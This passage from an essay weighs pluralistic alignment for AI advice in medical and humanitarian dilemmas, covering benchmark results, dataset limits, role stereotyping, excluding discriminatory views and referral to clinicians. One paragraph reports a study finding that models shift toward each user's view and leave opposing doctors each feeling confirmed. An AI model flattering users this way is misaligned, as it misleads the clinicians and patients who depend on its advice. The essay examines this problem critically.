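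For steerable pluralism, EthosAgents reached 58–67% accuracy on six of the seven models, compared with roughly 44% for guessing, as the questions have 2.3 options on average. For distributional pluralism, Zheng and colleagues report that VISPA came closest to people's answers on most models. In a separate test of LLaMA2-13B on general questions, the Jensen-Shannon distance fell from 0.56 with Modular Pluralism to 0.38 with EthosAgents and 0.25 with VISPA.

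These results don't show that any method can represent a panel of clinicians. Most of VITAL consists of situations from an earlier dataset, for which GPT-4 had generated the relevant values. Only the smaller survey and poll portion records answers from the public. The coverage scores therefore compare a model's answers with an AI's list of values. Some items, such as "Spanking my children", have little to do with clinical decisions. The models in the table are also small or old by the standards of 2026, so stronger models might do much better with a simple instruction. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives without separate models or a summariser.

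For steerable pluralism too, a model has to reach the right answer for the right reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions with organisations' policies and found that, in one domain, models were about equally accurate even though some followed the intended reasoning much better than others. A model told to put autonomy first might recommend respecting the woman's refusal because it misread her blood tests. It would pass a test that checked only its verdict, but could then make the wrong recommendation for the next patient.

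### One recommendation for each patient

The strongest practical objection to pluralistic models is that a patient can receive only one course of treatment. A balanced account of the disagreement is little help to a doctor whose patient may die tonight, or to a humanitarian worker deciding who gets the only seat on an evacuation flight. Sorensen and colleagues accept that their forms of pluralism don't suit every use, particularly where a developer needs to control a model's behaviour tightly.

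A model can still give one recommendation and add that doctors disagree about it. A hospital could decide in advance which policy the model should follow in an emergency, and keep the fuller range of views for when there is time to discuss them. This makes the response usable, but the hospital still needs an aggregation rule or someone with the authority to choose the policy.

Distributional pluralism has a worse problem: like the mixture in Nash learning, it can give identical patients opposite recommendations by chance. A user can also keep asking until the model gives the answer he wants. The chance of getting a particular answer at least once in k attempts is

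1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of getting it each time. With p at 0.5, three attempts give him an 87.5% chance.

Chance already affects medical treatment, since the care a patient gets may depend on which doctor is on duty. A model that always takes the same side removes that variation but imposes one side on every patient in the hospital. This is a reason to worry about consistent models, but I don't think it justifies having a model pick a side at random without disclosing it. A doctor can explain her decision and answer for it, whereas the model would have no reason for choosing one recommendation over the other.

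It is better to report the distribution. If the model says that about half of the doctors surveyed would insert the tube, every doctor gets the same information and learns that the question is open. But the model can only say this honestly if the developer has a good survey of the question, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that there may be no such data for many open-ended questions. A doctor may also treat a reported majority as the correct answer, so the response should give the reasons on each side as well as the numbers.

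### When a role becomes a stereotype

A model told to answer "as a humanitarian worker" may produce a caricature of the profession. It might always recommend strict neutrality, even though a coordinator from MSF could think the hospital should speak out. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences between the views of the people they describe. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model may react strongly to a group's name and exaggerate differences that its members don't show.

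Describing values instead of a profession reduces this risk. The instruction "Give priority to the patient's refusal, even if she may die" makes the model's assumption clear, and a clinician or an aid worker could hold that view. If the developer does use professional roles, it should compare the model's answers, and how much they vary, with those of real members of the profession on new cases. A single typical answer would hide the framework disagreement that Jafari and colleagues found among psychiatrists. Based on that finding, the researchers recommend training methods that preserve such differences.

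A competent patient's values should count for more than any profession's. The physicians writing in the Los Angeles Times recommend asking "What matters most to you?" when the medical evidence does not favour one option, and a steerable model could ask this and adapt its advice. This works well for the retired teacher with the heart condition. It doesn't settle the anorexia case, because doctors disagree about whether the woman's refusal reflects her own values or her illness.

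Steering can also turn into flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) found that two models readily shifted towards the user's view but did much less to point out conflicts of values. The study was small, with three people coding responses to conversations the researchers had written. Still, the danger is real for a hospital, where a doctor who favours the tube and a colleague who opposes it could each come away believing that the model had confirmed their view.

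### Views a model should not represent

Some views should be left out of the answer, however many people hold them. A panel member might want to give the evacuation seat to the patient who shares her nationality, or think that people with anorexia have forfeited their right to care. A distributionally pluralistic model would reproduce such views in proportion to their popularity, and an Overton-pluralistic model could make them look respectable.

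The usual reply is to set firm limits and allow a range of answers within them. Sorensen and colleagues allow for restrictions, such as safety, on which answers count as reasonable, and for a ban on steering models towards attributes such as hate speech. Suppose 50% of a panel would insert the tube, 40% would respect the refusal and 10% would discharge the woman because they blame her for her illness. A developer could exclude the last view and rescale the others to 56% and 44%.

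Someone then has to set the limits, which brings back the problem of whose values count. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* raises this objection to its own method, since a researcher who decides which reasons count as principled is already imposing a perspective. But some limits are less arbitrary than others. The Red Cross's principle of impartiality and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva both forbid discrimination by nationality, so clinicians and humanitarian workers have a shared basis for excluding nationality as a reason. They have no similar agreement on whether the seat should go to the patient with the most to gain or the patient who is worst off, so a developer should be much more reluctant to rule out either answer.

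### Referring the decision to a person

A model can also set out the considerations and leave the decision to someone else, as response B does in the evacuation case. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, supports a similar role for AI in the Harvard Gazette article *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025). She thinks AI could help patients understand what to expect from an illness, including how impaired they might become and whether doctors could relieve their pain. But she doubts that people would ever want to give up their humanity in such serious decisions.

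Referral respects the people who know the patient and lets the model give everyone the same account of the disagreement without choosing a side. For the woman with anorexia, a useful referral would include what the treating team needs to establish, such as whether she understands that she could die, and how quickly the team has to decide.

Referring the decision doesn't remove the disagreement, because two doctors who read the same balanced response may still treat the same woman differently. Referral can also fail when nobody is available to take the decision. A nurse alone in a field hospital at night may be asking the model because she can't reach the triage team. The developer has to decide beforehand what the model should tell her if the plane is about to leave.
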